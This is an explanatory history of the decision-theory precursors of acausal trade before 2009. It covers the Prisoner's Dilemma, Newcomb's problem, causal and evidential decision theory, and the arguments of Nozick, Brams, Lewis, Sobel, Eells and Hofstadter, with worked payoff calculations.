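# Subjunctive reciprocity and other precursors of acausal trade before 2009

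## What acausal trade is, and the two puzzles behind it

Acausal trade is an exchange between agents with no causal contact, in which each does something the other wants because it concludes that the other will reciprocate if and only if it does its part. The agents cannot communicate, so each predicts what the other wants and how it would decide, and acts on that prediction. Contributors to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, call this a "speculative form of cooperation", which is fair because neither agent can ever find out whether the other kept its side.

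Suppose two agents live so far apart that no signal from either will ever reach the other. One wants as many bells as possible to exist and lives in a region with plenty of stone and almost no metal. The other wants the same for statues and lives in a region with plenty of metal ore and hardly any stone. In a year, the bell-lover could make 10 bells or 100 statues, and the statue-lover could make 10 statues or 100 bells. If each makes what it likes, they produce 10 bells and 10 statues, but if each makes what the other likes, they produce 100 of each.

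No goods have to travel between the agents, because each cares how many bells or statues exist, not who holds them. People often care about things they will never see, odd as that may sound. LessWrong's wiki article *Acausal trade* gives the examples of the suffering of strangers in distant countries and of people long dead. The harder question is why the bell-lover should make any statues. If the statue-lover is already casting bells, the bell-lover could make 10 more bells instead of statues, for a total of 110.

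The term "acausal trade" and its theory came out of discussions after 2009 on LessWrong, a site for essays on reasoning and decision-making. Joshua Fox (2012) wrote the site's wiki article, *Acausal trade*, in March of that year. This history therefore stops at 2009 and covers the arguments from which those discussions started.

According to the wiki, those arguments include Douglas Hofstadter's superrationality and the work of Gary Drescher. Superrational agents take into account that they all reason alike and know it. Drescher's "subjunctive reciprocity" gives an agent a reason to cooperate with others who would cooperate if it did, even though its cooperation does not cause theirs. The wiki describes acausal trade as going further than either, since the parties need not resemble each other, want the same things or even be sure that the other exists.

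### Six parts of the idea

The wiki article is not an agreed standard. When the site's staff reprinted it in *Gems from the Wiki* (Fox), one commenter found it confusing and wrong in various details. To compare the earlier arguments with the later idea, the rest of this section breaks the definition down into this report's own six-part checklist.

1. Dependence without causation: the two choices go together although neither brings about the other. Whether the statue-lover casts bells has to hang on whether the bell-lover carves statues, with no signal to carry the influence. The link might come from a shared way of thinking or from very accurate prediction.

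2. Knowledge by modelling: each agent knows the other by reasoning or simulation, without contact. Simulation has an awkward feature here, because an agent that simulates a partner who is simulating it in turn may never finish. The author of *Acausal normalcy* therefore suggests that agents write out arguments or formal proofs about each other, which can be self-supporting without an endless regress. Whether agents could get even that far is in dispute. A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, a LessWrong post, objects that parties with no contact have no description of each other to begin from, and that the possible partners are too many for even a superintelligence to model one by one. The wiki's contributors concede part of this. On their account an agent may have to estimate the probability that a suitable partner exists, and scale its favours to that estimate.

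3. Differing goals: the agents want different things, so that there is something to exchange. If both wanted bells, each would make bells anyway and neither would be doing the other a favour.

4. Conditionality: each gives only because the other would, and would keep its effort for itself otherwise. An agent that gives whatever happens is generous, but its partner has no reason to give anything back.

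5. Terms of exchange: something settles which of the many possible deals the parties carry out. The bell-lover might offer a full year of statues for a full year of bells, or half a year for a full one, and the two cannot haggle.

6. Reach beyond contact: the partner may be out of reach for good, for instance so far away that light from one will never arrive at the other.

Much of the doubt about acausal trade concerns whether each side's action really depends on the other's. *Who's afraid of acausal trades* describes a student of history who learns that a lost civilisation liked to have apples in particular places and paid for them with gifts to charity. The student judges that a descendant of that civilisation probably survives and would still pay, and so puts an apple in the right spot. One commenter replies that this trade is only half acausal, since the descendant can go and look for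 the apple. If the descendant can't look, the gift depends on what the descendant expects the student to do. A descendant who already expects an apple will make the gift whether or not the apple is there, so the student has a reason to place it only if that expectation somehow tracks the student's actual choice.

The wiki discusses a version of this objection, in which an agent plans to back out at the last moment after its partner has committed. Its answer is that a sufficiently good predictor would have foreseen this and would not have committed. That answer works only if the prediction is good enough, so conditionality is no more secure than the agents' knowledge of each other. Conditionality also doesn't oblige an agent to cooperate with everyone. In a discussion on the same site, *Acausal trade confuses me. Is the following right?*, a commenter notes that the decision theories the site's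 members favour cooperate with copies of themselves but not necessarily with "DefectBot", a program that defects against everyone.

The terms of exchange received little formal attention even long after 2009. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) proposed that all the cooperating agents should maximise the same impartially weighted sum of everybody's goals. That rule is definite, but the agents still have to arrive at the same weights without consulting one another. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) found no earlier work on this form of cooperation with a formal game-theoretic model that covered equilibria or bargaining. The closest was a 2017 sequence of posts by Armstrong with a toy model of acausal trade, in which the players have different goals and are unsure whether the others exist. Writers of the 1970s or 1980s can't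 fairly be faulted for lacking a theory of terms, but it is still useful to ask whether they saw the need for one.

A short Alignment Forum post, *Acausal Trade*, distinguishes between an agent facing a copy of itself in the next room and one facing a copy in another universe. Copies in neighbouring rooms will interact after they have chosen, but copies in different universes never will. The post uses the phrase "fully" acausal trade only for the second case, and reports that a simple way of breaking such a trade works between universes but fails between rooms. A commenter thought the underlying phenomenon was the same in both cases. The distinction still matters for the history because the players in most of the earlier puzzles are like the copies in neighbouring rooms.

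### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The bell-lover's temptation to keep making bells is one of a family of puzzles much older than the phrase "acausal trade". In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed such puzzles in 1950 at the Rand Corporation, which studied game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy. Albert Tucker added the prison story to make the idea accessible to an audience of Stanford psychologists.

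In the story, a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and makes each the same offer. A robber who confesses while the other stays silent goes free, and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor firearms charge. Staying silent is the cooperative move and confessing is defection. With points in place of prison terms, and more points being better, the usual numbers are these, with your payoff before the other player's:

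| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The argument for defecting is that it gets you more points whatever the other player does. If the other player cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. This is reasoning by dominance, the principle that an option is right if it does better in every possible state of the world. To use it, you need to know only your own payoffs and nothing about how the other player thinks. But the other player can reason in the same way, and then you each get 1 point when you could have had 3.

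The dilemma itself depends only on the order of the four payoffs, but their sizes mean that the players cannot improve on mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other, because 3 points is more than the average of 5 and 0.

A second story in the same encyclopedia entry shows the connection with trade. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and both would rather have two caps than one. Each must choose whether to keep their cap or give it to the other. Each is better off keeping it whatever the other does, but both would gain from the swap. Any exchange that nobody enforces has this form, including the bells and statues example. The bell-lover gets 110 bells if it alone keeps its effort for itself, 100 if both give, 10 if both keep, and 0 if it alone gives.

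Ordinary traders get around the difficulty because courts enforce their contracts, or because they expect to deal with each other again and care about their reputations. Agents who will never meet can't rely on any of this. Anyone who thinks acausal trade can be rational must therefore find a flaw in the dominance argument for at least some games played only once.

### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem challenges that argument. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), Nozick later called it the most consequential party he had attended. He published the problem in 1969 and returned to it in 1974 and 1993 (Schmidtz and Wright, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, 2008).

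You face two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed what you will do. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted you would take both. You know all of this.

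| | The predictor foresaw one-boxing | The predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

By the dominance principle, you should take both boxes. The predictor has already made its prediction, so the million is either there or not, and either way you get $1,000 more by also taking the transparent box.

The expected payoffs, however, favour taking only the opaque box. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, whichever choice people make, someone who takes only the opaque box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Someone who takes both can expect 0.99 × $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher average whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

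Dominance reasoning is safe only when your choice has no influence on which state of the world you are in. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and so decides not to study. He is wrong because studying changes his chance of passing. In Newcomb's problem, though, your choice seems to have no such influence. It is strong evidence about what is in the box, but it can't change the contents, because the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty.

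### Causal and evidential decision theory

Philosophers turned this clash into two rival accounts of rational choice. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should consider how good the news of its action would be, while causal decision theory holds that it should consider only what the action would cause. Both theories value an action as a weighted average of its possible outcomes, but they use different weights.

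Richard Jeffrey set out the evidential formula in 1965, and the philosopher Brad Armendt gives it in a general form. In the notation used here, where A is an action, S ranges over the possible states of the world and u is the value of an outcome, it reads:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S)

The weight P(S | A) is the probability of state S given action A. In Newcomb's problem, the probability of a full box is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing, so the formula gives the $990,000 and $11,000 above.

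Robert Stalnaker proposed a different weight in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in print in 1978:

U(A) = Σ P(A > S) × u(A and S)

Here "A > S" means that if one were to do A, S would obtain. Because your choice does not cause the prediction, the probability that the box would be full if you took it alone is the same as the probability that it would be full if you took both. Call that probability q. One-boxing is then worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, so the causal formula favors two-boxing, as dominance reasoning does.

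The two formulas usually give the same advice, since actions that are good news, such as studying, are usually good news because of what they cause. Their defenders therefore have to argue from unusual cases. One objection to the evidential theory comes from medical versions of Newcomb's problem, in which a disease and a pleasant habit share a common cause and neither produces the other. Evidentialists appear to be committed to giving up the habit, even though doing so would not prevent the disease. The objection to the causal theory is that one-boxers end up rich. Causal theorists answer that the predictor rewards irrationality, and some add that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, even though the act itself remains a mistake. They still recommend taking both boxes when the predictor is infallible, because someone who one-boxed would have done better by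 taking both. Horwich, in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, doubted that intuitions about familiar decisions could settle the question.

The bell-lover's best choice depends on which side of the dispute is right. By the evidential formula, giving is worth 100 bells times the probability that the statue-lover gives, given that the bell-lover gives. Keeping is worth 10 bells plus 100 times the probability that the statue-lover gives, given that the bell-lover keeps. Giving is better whenever the first probability exceeds the second by more than 0.1. A causal theorist will say that the bell-lover can't affect what the statue-lover does, so the same probability applies to both choices and keeping is always better by 10 bells. Lewis argued in *Prisoners Dilemma* that the prisoners face the same conflict as the person choosing boxes in Newcomb's problem.

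## Newcomb's problem and the case for cooperating with a similar reasoner

Nozick used the prisoner's dilemma as an illustration in 1969, in the essay that introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophers, and ten years later Lewis argued that the two problems are the same. The claim matters for acausal trade because near-perfect predictors are hard to find, while agents who think somewhat alike are common. If similarity can replace prediction, then anyone with a reason to take one box also has a reason to cooperate with a similar reasoner, meaning an agent who decides in so similar a way that the two choices tend to match.

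### Nozick's two principles

Nozick's essay sets dominance against the maximising of expected utility. As Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, states the dominance principle, it requires an action that does better than its rival under some way of dividing the world into states. The trouble lies in the words "some way". If the states are a full box and an empty box, taking both boxes wins in each. But one can also divide the states by whether the predictor is right:

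| | The predictor is right | The predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Taking both boxes dominates if the states are "the box is full" and "the box is empty", but neither choice dominates if they are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". Dominance reasoning therefore needs a rule about which divisions count. One possible rule admits only states that are equally probable whichever action the agent takes. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100 about one-boxers and two-boxers alike, this rule allows "the predictor is right". It excludes "the box is full", which is far more probable given one-boxing, and so blocks the usual argument for taking both boxes. Nozick leaned towards this view in his 1963 doctoral dissertation, though Newcomb's example already made him hesitate. By 1969 he thought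 the test should be whether the action influences the state. That test allows "full" and "empty" as states, and Nozick favoured taking both boxes.

Benford (2010), who published several papers with William Newcomb, quotes Nozick's remark that people divide almost evenly on the problem, with many on each side thinking the other side silly. According to Benford, Newcomb would have taken only the opaque box.

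The same essay contains a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins. Nozick supposed that brothers might share an inherited disposition to take the dominant action, defecting. One brother's choice is then evidence about his genes, and his genes are evidence about what the other brother will do. Nozick noted that the evidence weakens at each step because neither link is certain. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all pairs of brothers carry the gene, that carriers defect nine times in ten, and that non-carriers cooperate nine times in ten. A brother who defects is a carrier with probability 0.9, so the other brother also defects with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

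In this story, the two choices are correlated because they have a common origin, and nobody predicts either one. Nozick saw a similar pattern in Newcomb's problem, where your earlier state helps explain both the prediction and your choice. By his rule, each brother should defect, because neither can influence what the other does.

### Brams: two players who predict each other

The political scientist Steven Brams drew a more hopeful conclusion in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma* (1975), which described the Prisoner's Dilemma as a "symmetricized" version of Newcomb's problem. Only one player is predictable in Newcomb's problem, but Brams assumed that both prisoners are, treating one as a leader and the other as a follower.

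Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the follower predicts the leader's move and then makes the same move. If the prediction is right with probability p, a leader who cooperates expects 3p points. A leader who defects gets 5 points when the prediction is wrong and 1 when it is right, for an expected 5 − 4p. Cooperating is therefore better when p exceeds 5/7.

The follower is also tempted to defect, since a follower who foresees that the leader will cooperate could collect 5 points instead of 3. The arrangement therefore works only if the leader can foresee such a defection, which is a reason to assume that both players are predictable.

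Brams presented his result as consistent with metagame theory, in which players choose rules for responding to one another instead of single moves. Metagame theory already had a cooperative solution to the dilemma, and Brams offered a probabilistic reason for players to arrive at it. He also discussed the tragedy of the commons, in which herders sharing a pasture each add animals until the grass gives out, and arms races. A government that expects its rival to foresee and match a build-up has some reason to hold back.

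If a follower gives if and only if it expects the leader to give, its giving is almost as conditional as in a trade. But this depends on how well the players can predict each other, and two isolated agents need some basis for their predictions.

### Lewis: the other prisoner as a replica

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) began by changing the prisoners' payoffs to make the two puzzles easy to compare. Each prisoner can take a transparent box containing $1,000 or leave it. Leaving it puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box for the other prisoner. If both leave the thousand, each gets a million, and if both take it, each gets only the thousand. If just one takes it, that prisoner gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Each prisoner therefore faces the same payoffs as the person choosing boxes in Newcomb's problem.

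Lewis then described a prisoner's situation by three conditions: (1) you may take a thousand or leave it; (2) you may also get a million, but nothing you do now affects whether you do; and (3) you will get the million if and only if the other prisoner leaves his thousand. Newcomb's problem shares the first two conditions, but there you get the million if and only if someone has predicted that you will leave your thousand. Lewis removed this difference in four steps.

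1. The prediction need not come first. Making it early is a good way to ensure that your choice can't affect it, but a prediction made at the same time or afterwards would serve as well, provided your choice still had no effect on it.

2. Nobody need make a prediction at all. It is enough that some process goes on whose outcome could support a prediction, and that your million depends on the outcome. A computer could send a pulse of current to a machine that puts money in the box, and no one need ever think of the pulse as a forecast.

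3. Simulation is a process of this kind. Someone could make a replica of you, put it in a replica of your predicament, and watch whether it takes its thousand. The replica might be a duplicate made atom for atom, but it might equally be a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus.

4. The most easily available replica is another person in the same position, such as your fellow prisoner. "Your replica leaves its thousand" then becomes "the other prisoner leaves the other thousand", which is the prisoner's own third condition.

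The last step looks the weakest, since the prisoner in the next cell may be nothing like you. Lewis conceded that the other prisoner is probably not a very exact replica, but replied that a poor replica is enough, because the disagreement over Newcomb's problem never depended on a good predictor.

### How much similarity is enough

Lewis measured reliability by averaging two probabilities, a and b. In your estimation, a is the probability that the replica takes its thousand given that you take yours, and b is the probability that it leaves its thousand given that you leave yours. If r is the value of the thousand as a fraction of the value of the million, then leaving the thousand is worth b and taking it is worth r + (1 − a), measured in millions. By the evidential formula, leaving is better when a + b exceeds 1 + r, that is, when the average of a and b exceeds (1 + r)/2. If value is proportional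 to money, r is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.5005, as it was for the predictor. If a second million would matter less to you than the first thousand, r is larger and so is the threshold.

The average can pass this test even when the other prisoner is very likely to defect. Suppose you think the other will take the thousand with probability 0.99 if you take yours, and with probability 0.98 if you leave yours. Then a is 0.99 and b is 0.02, for an average of 0.505. Leaving the thousand has an expected value of 0.02 × $1,000,000, or $20,000, while taking it has an expected value of $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $11,000. A difference of one percentage point in the other prisoner's probability of defecting is enough to make leaving the thousand the better choice by this calculation, because the million is so much bigger than the thousand.

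With ordinary payoffs, the choices must be more likely to match for cooperating to be better. Suppose the probability of a match, p, is the same whichever option you take. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the evidential calculation for two similar prisoners has the same form as the one for Brams's leader. Cooperating is better when 3p exceeds 5 − 4p, so the threshold is again 5/7, or about 0.714. Nozick's brothers are above it, with a probability of 0.82. By the evidential formula, cooperating is worth 2.46 points to each of them and defecting 1.72.

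The same calculation works for any Prisoner's Dilemma between two players with the same payoffs. Write T for what a lone defector gets, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, and S for what a lone cooperator gets. Cooperating is better by the evidential formula when

p > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P))

T − S is the difference in payoff between exploiting the other player and being exploited, and R − P is what each player gains if both cooperate rather than both defect. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, T − S is always larger than R − P, so the threshold is above one half.

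| Game | T, R, P, S | Match needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis's prisoners | $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000, $0 | 0.5005 |
| Bells and statues | 110, 100, 10, 0 | 0.55 |
| The usual points | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.714 |
| A case from Badici | $2,100, $1,100, $1,000, $0 | 0.9545 |

Partial similarity is therefore enough for some exchanges but not for others. In Badici's case, mutual cooperation brings each player only $100 more than mutual defection, so only players who reason almost identically would find it worth the risk to cooperate.

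The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that any two-player, two-move Prisoner's Dilemma can be represented in the form Lewis used. This is true of the order of the payoffs but not always of their sizes. In Lewis's version, defecting brings an extra thousand whatever the other prisoner does. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it brings 2 extra points if the other prisoner cooperates and 1 if the other defects. So the evidential reasoner's low threshold in Lewis's game can't be assumed to apply to other games.

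All these probabilities are the agent's own estimates, and there is some evidence that people do treat their own behavior as a guide to other people's. The encyclopedia describes work by the social scientists John Orbell and Robyn Dawes on Prisoner's Dilemmas that players may decline to enter. They found that players who expected cooperation based this on their own tendency to cooperate, not on an ability to discern their opponents' characters. That expectation may be wrong. The calculation also needs a different belief, that the other player's choice would still match one's own if one chose differently.

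### Why Lewis still defected

Lewis's argument shows that the two puzzles should get the same answer, but not which answer is correct. Some people take one box because those who do will probably find a million, and some cooperate with a like-minded partner because those who do will probably meet with cooperation. Lewis called these views "one opinion in two guises". Taking both boxes likewise goes with defecting, and Lewis would do both, no matter how alike the partners were or how certain they were of deciding alike.

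Lewis's reason was the second of the three conditions, from which the usual argument for taking both boxes follows. He didn't deny that pairs of replicas who cooperate end up richer than pairs who defect, but he compared what you get with what you would have got if you alone had acted differently. With the usual points, if the other prisoner cooperates with probability q whatever you do, defecting earns you 1 + q more points on average than cooperating.

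Leslie (1991) thought that Lewis had not accepted the force of his own points. Leslie imagined having a double in another half of the universe, who would throw a stone if Leslie did. Throwing the stone doesn't cause the double to throw, so Leslie spoke of "quasi-causing" the other throw, and held that this was just as good as causing it for getting things done. On his view, he could kill a bird in the other half of the universe by throwing a stone appropriately in his own.

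Leslie and Lewis disagree about what to hold fixed when imagining a different choice. Leslie holds the likeness fixed, so his double's act would change along with his own, whereas Lewis holds the other person's act fixed, so the two would no longer match if he acted differently. Someone who cooperates with a replica has to prefer Leslie's approach, and neither the payoffs nor the probability of a match can settle whether that preference is correct.

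Lewis was also answering people who refused to draw lessons from a case as fanciful as Newcomb's. He pointed out that Prisoner's Dilemmas, which he considered Newcomb problems, are "deplorably common in real life". Arif Ahmed later examined supposedly realistic Newcomb problems in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* and rejected most of them. According to the blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, the only ones he accepted were versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which neither cooperating nor defecting is obviously wrong. The post argues that Newcomb's original story is more realistic than these, because believing that someone has predicted your choice is enough to face the problem.

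Nozick later became less sure of his own answer. Reason's *Evolution in Action*, a review of his later work, reports that he came to give some weight to both the evidential and the causal argument because nobody can be fully confident of either. Suppose the mixture is a weighted average of the two formulas. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99 times in 100, one-boxing is ahead by $979,000 on the evidential formula and behind by $1,000 on the causal one, so a weight of about one in a thousand on the evidential side is enough to favour one box. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner who makes the same choice nine times in ten, cooperating is ahead by 1.3 points on the evidential formula. It is behind by 1.5 on the causal one if the other player is as likely to cooperate as not, so the evidential side needs more than half the weight to favour cooperating. So a person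 who is unsure which theory is right could reasonably take one box and still defect.

*Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (Schmidt-Petri, 2005) used Lewis's equivalence to explain why one-boxers and two-boxers are each so sure they are right. Game theory supports defecting in a dilemma played once and cooperating in one that repeats indefinitely, so the paper concluded that one should take both boxes in a single Newcomb problem and one box in an endless series. This may well explain the appeal of one-boxing, but it gives agents who will never meet no reason to cooperate.

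### Sobel: a match can have the wrong source

Jordan Howard Sobel objected in 1985 that some Prisoner's Dilemmas are Newcomb problems and some are not. In Badici's account, Sobel considered only "near-certainty" cases. In a near-certainty Newcomb problem, taking one box makes it nearly certain that the box is full, and taking both makes it nearly certain that it is empty. In a near-certainty Prisoner's Dilemma, each prisoner is nearly certain that the other will make the same choice. A prisoner can be nearly certain of this without facing a near-certainty Newcomb problem.

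The p in the thresholds above has to be the probability of a match given each option, which can be very different from the overall probability that two people will do the same thing. Suppose you are 99 per cent sure that you will stay silent. You are also 99 per cent sure that your partner will, but only because a mutual friend has told you that your partner never talks to prosecutors. The probability that your choices match is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.98. But your partner would be just as likely to stay silent if you confessed, so your choice is no evidence about your partner's. With the usual points, cooperating is worth 2.97 and defecting 4.96, so even the evidential formula favours defecting.

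Sobel accepted that psychological twins face a Newcomb problem, because they think alike and so each one's choice is evidence about the other's. Badici therefore argues that the objection does not refute Lewis's thesis. Lewis's replicas reason alike, whereas Sobel's near-certainty requires only that they reach the same decision. That seems a fair defence of Lewis, but it implies that a long record of agreement between two agents is not enough to justify cooperating on the basis of similarity, because they may have agreed for unrelated reasons.

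José Luis Bermúdez went further in 2013. He argued that prisoners who are highly confident of matching can't take seriously the two outcomes in which they differ, and so are no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Badici replies that Lewis never needed high confidence. With the usual payoffs, a matching probability of 0.75 is enough, since the evidential formula gives cooperating 2.25 points and defecting 2. The prisoners then have a one in four chance of differing, so they can take all four outcomes seriously. Bermúdez's objection therefore applies only to perfect or almost perfect replicas.

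He also argued that a predictor isn't a player, because it has no preferences among the outcomes and only registers what the chooser will do. Badici answers that the predictor can be said to prefer being right. But a predictor that cares only about being right gains nothing from the chooser taking one box, so it would make a poor trading partner. Sobel's *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas* (1991) examined versions in which both the chooser and the predictor prefer a correctly predicted choice of one box to a correctly predicted choice of two, so the million begins to look like a payment for something the predictor wants.

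### The tickle defence

Another criticism concerns the evidence itself. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey wanted evidential decision theory to agree with causal decision theory about Newcomb's problem, and they argued that an agent's self-knowledge would make it do so.

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the idea with an example in which you feel a tickle in your left little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once you know whether your finger tickles, the probability that the million is there is the same whether you take one box or both, so the evidential formula favours taking both by $1,000. Statisticians say that the tickle "screens off" the contents of the box from the choice.

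Nobody has such a finger, but Eells argued that a sophisticated agent always has something equivalent, which is knowledge of its own beliefs and desires. He called this a "metatickle". He assumed that any common cause of the prediction and the choice can affect what a rational agent chooses only through the agent's beliefs and desires. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) gives the first premise of Eells's defence as the claim that a rational agent's choices depend only on beliefs, desires and rational deliberation, and that the agent knows this. An agent who knows its own beliefs and desires therefore already has any information about the common cause that its choice could provide. In Jeffrey's version of the argument, your choice may be evidence about the box early in deliberation, but at the end you act on your final beliefs and desires, and the act gives you no evidence beyond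 what you already have from them.

Nozick had noticed part of this in 1969. In one of his examples, an inherited tendency leads people to choose an academic life over an athlete's. He admitted in a note that preferring the academic life should be as good a sign of the tendency as choosing it, so someone who prefers it but picks athletics has little reason to feel reassured.

The example of the brothers shows how a tickle can undermine the case for cooperating. Suppose one of them can tell, from how strongly he is drawn to defect, that he carries the gene. His brother carries it too and will defect with probability 0.9, whatever he does. He can then expect 0.3 points from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. If he can tell that he lacks the gene, his brother will cooperate with probability 0.9, and defecting is still better, with 4.6 expected points against 2.7. The 0.82 probability of a match,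 which justified cooperating, held only while he didn't know whether he carried the gene.

Huttegger describes several gaps in the argument. Eells's basic version does not make clear where the agent's beliefs and desires come from, or whether the relevant ones are those it starts with or those it arrives at. Brian Skyrms, who modelled deliberation as a process, pointed out that leaning towards one option gives you evidence about the box, which changes the expected value of your options and may in turn change your leaning. He showed that the kind of deliberation Eells and Jeffrey had in mind does not reliably make the two theories agree. In Huttegger's own models, the theories conflict only where agents expect not to be fully effective, which might happen if they doubt that they will carry out their decisions.

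Replicas are also a problem for the tickle defence. The brothers' gene acts before either of them starts to think, so a brother could detect it in time to use the information. But if two agents match because they go through the same reasoning, each can learn where that reasoning leads only by finishing it, and by then there is nothing left to decide. The tickle defence is therefore strongest against similarities of temperament or upbringing, which people can often recognise in themselves, and weaker against agents who share a decision procedure.

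### From a similar reasoner to a trading partner

This work mainly contributed to the later idea a form of dependence without causation that doesn't need an extraordinary predictor. Another agent can take the predictor's place, and if there is enough to gain from cooperating, the two agents need only be roughly alike. Lewis and the evidentialists disagreed about whether this kind of dependence is a reason to act. Lewis's replicas of bits and beads also hint at the idea of learning about another agent by modelling it, although his prisoners never build any. Each prisoner needs only an opinion about how alike they are, and knows from the rules of the game what the other wants.

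The prisoners have nearly the same goal, since each wants money, and their positions are mirror images. Lewis's argument relies on this, because a replica's choice is informative about yours only if the replica faces a replica of your predicament. The bell-lover and the statue-lover are in different predicaments. If the bell-lover decides to make statues, a partner who "does the same" might also make statues, which does not help the bell-lover. Extending the argument to them requires showing that giving on one side is correlated with giving on the other, even when the gifts are different acts.

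The terms of exchange do not come up either, because the payoffs allow only one deal. Lewis's version also lacks conditionality, since each prisoner simply takes the thousand or leaves it. In Brams's version, the rule that the follower adopts is conditional.

The prisoners are only temporarily out of contact, but Leslie can never reach his double. If Leslie wants a bird killed in the other half of the universe, his double wants one killed in Leslie's half, so when both throw their stones, each does what the other wanted. This is already an exchange of favours between agents who cannot influence each other. It works because a perfect double is certain to return the favour. Agents who are merely similar, or who want different things, would need some other reason to expect a favour in return.

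## The symmetry argument, from Rapoport to Hofstadter's superrationality

Lewis's prisoners choose alike because one happens to resemble the other, and Nozick's brothers choose alike because they share a gene. An older argument for cooperating relies instead on the players' rationality. Two perfectly rational players who face the same problem should reach the same answer, just as two people adding the same column of figures should. If the argument is sound, each player needs to know only that the other is rational too, and no predictor or family likeness is necessary.

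### The argument step by step

Suppose two players meet once in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual points.

1. The game is symmetric. Both players have the same options and the same payoffs, so they face one and the same problem.
2. Both are rational, each knows that the other is rational, each knows that the other knows this, and so on.
3. If reason prescribes an answer to the problem, it prescribes that answer to both players.
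4. Either both will cooperate, then, or both will defect. The outcomes in which one exploits the other can't happen.
5. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect.
6. So reason prescribes cooperating.

Critics mostly accept that perfectly rational players would make the same choice. They reject the conclusion that both should cooperate, since two players who both defect also make the same choice.

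Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, credits the argument to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, who proposed it in *Two-Person Game Theory* (1966). Rapoport did not press it strongly and later preferred the solution from metagame theory. The philosopher Lawrence Davis took it more seriously, in "Prisoners, Paradox, and Rationality" (1977) and again in 1985. According to *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), Davis tried to show that under certain conditions cooperating is rationally prescribed in a game played only once.

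Howard's statement of the argument requires both players to be completely rational and to know everything there is to know about the situation, including each other's rationality. Howard found the reasoning unusual but not unique. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had described a Calvinist who abstains from sin in order to have been saved. The Calvinist believes God has already decided whom to save, so abstaining can't earn salvation, but he still hopes to make it certain by living as the saved do. Some people might vote on similar grounds. One vote almost never decides an election, but a voter may think that if he votes, many citizens with similar predispositions will have voted too.

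Howard also listed three arguments for defecting. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Defecting is also the cautious choice, because it guarantees at least 1 point while cooperating may bring nothing. The third and strongest argument is dominance. An advocate of symmetry has to explain why none of these should persuade a rational player to defect.

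A milder version of the argument doesn't need the players to be certain of matching. Collins (2022) presents it in *The Prisoner's Dilemma Paradox* with prison terms of one year each if both stay silent, five each if both confess, and ten for a silent prisoner whose partner confesses and goes free. This is again the evidential calculation for similar reasoners, with the same threshold of 0.714, but the reason to expect a match is now shared rationality. In the strict version, a mismatch is impossible.

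### Hofstadter: an answer that everyone works out

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, reprinted the June 1983 *Scientific American* column in which he gave the argument its best-known form. He had written to twenty friends, asking each to choose a single move to play against all the others for dollars instead of points. If everyone cooperated, each would collect $57 (19 × $3), and if everyone defected, each would collect $19. Fourteen defected, but Hofstadter thought the rational answer was to cooperate.

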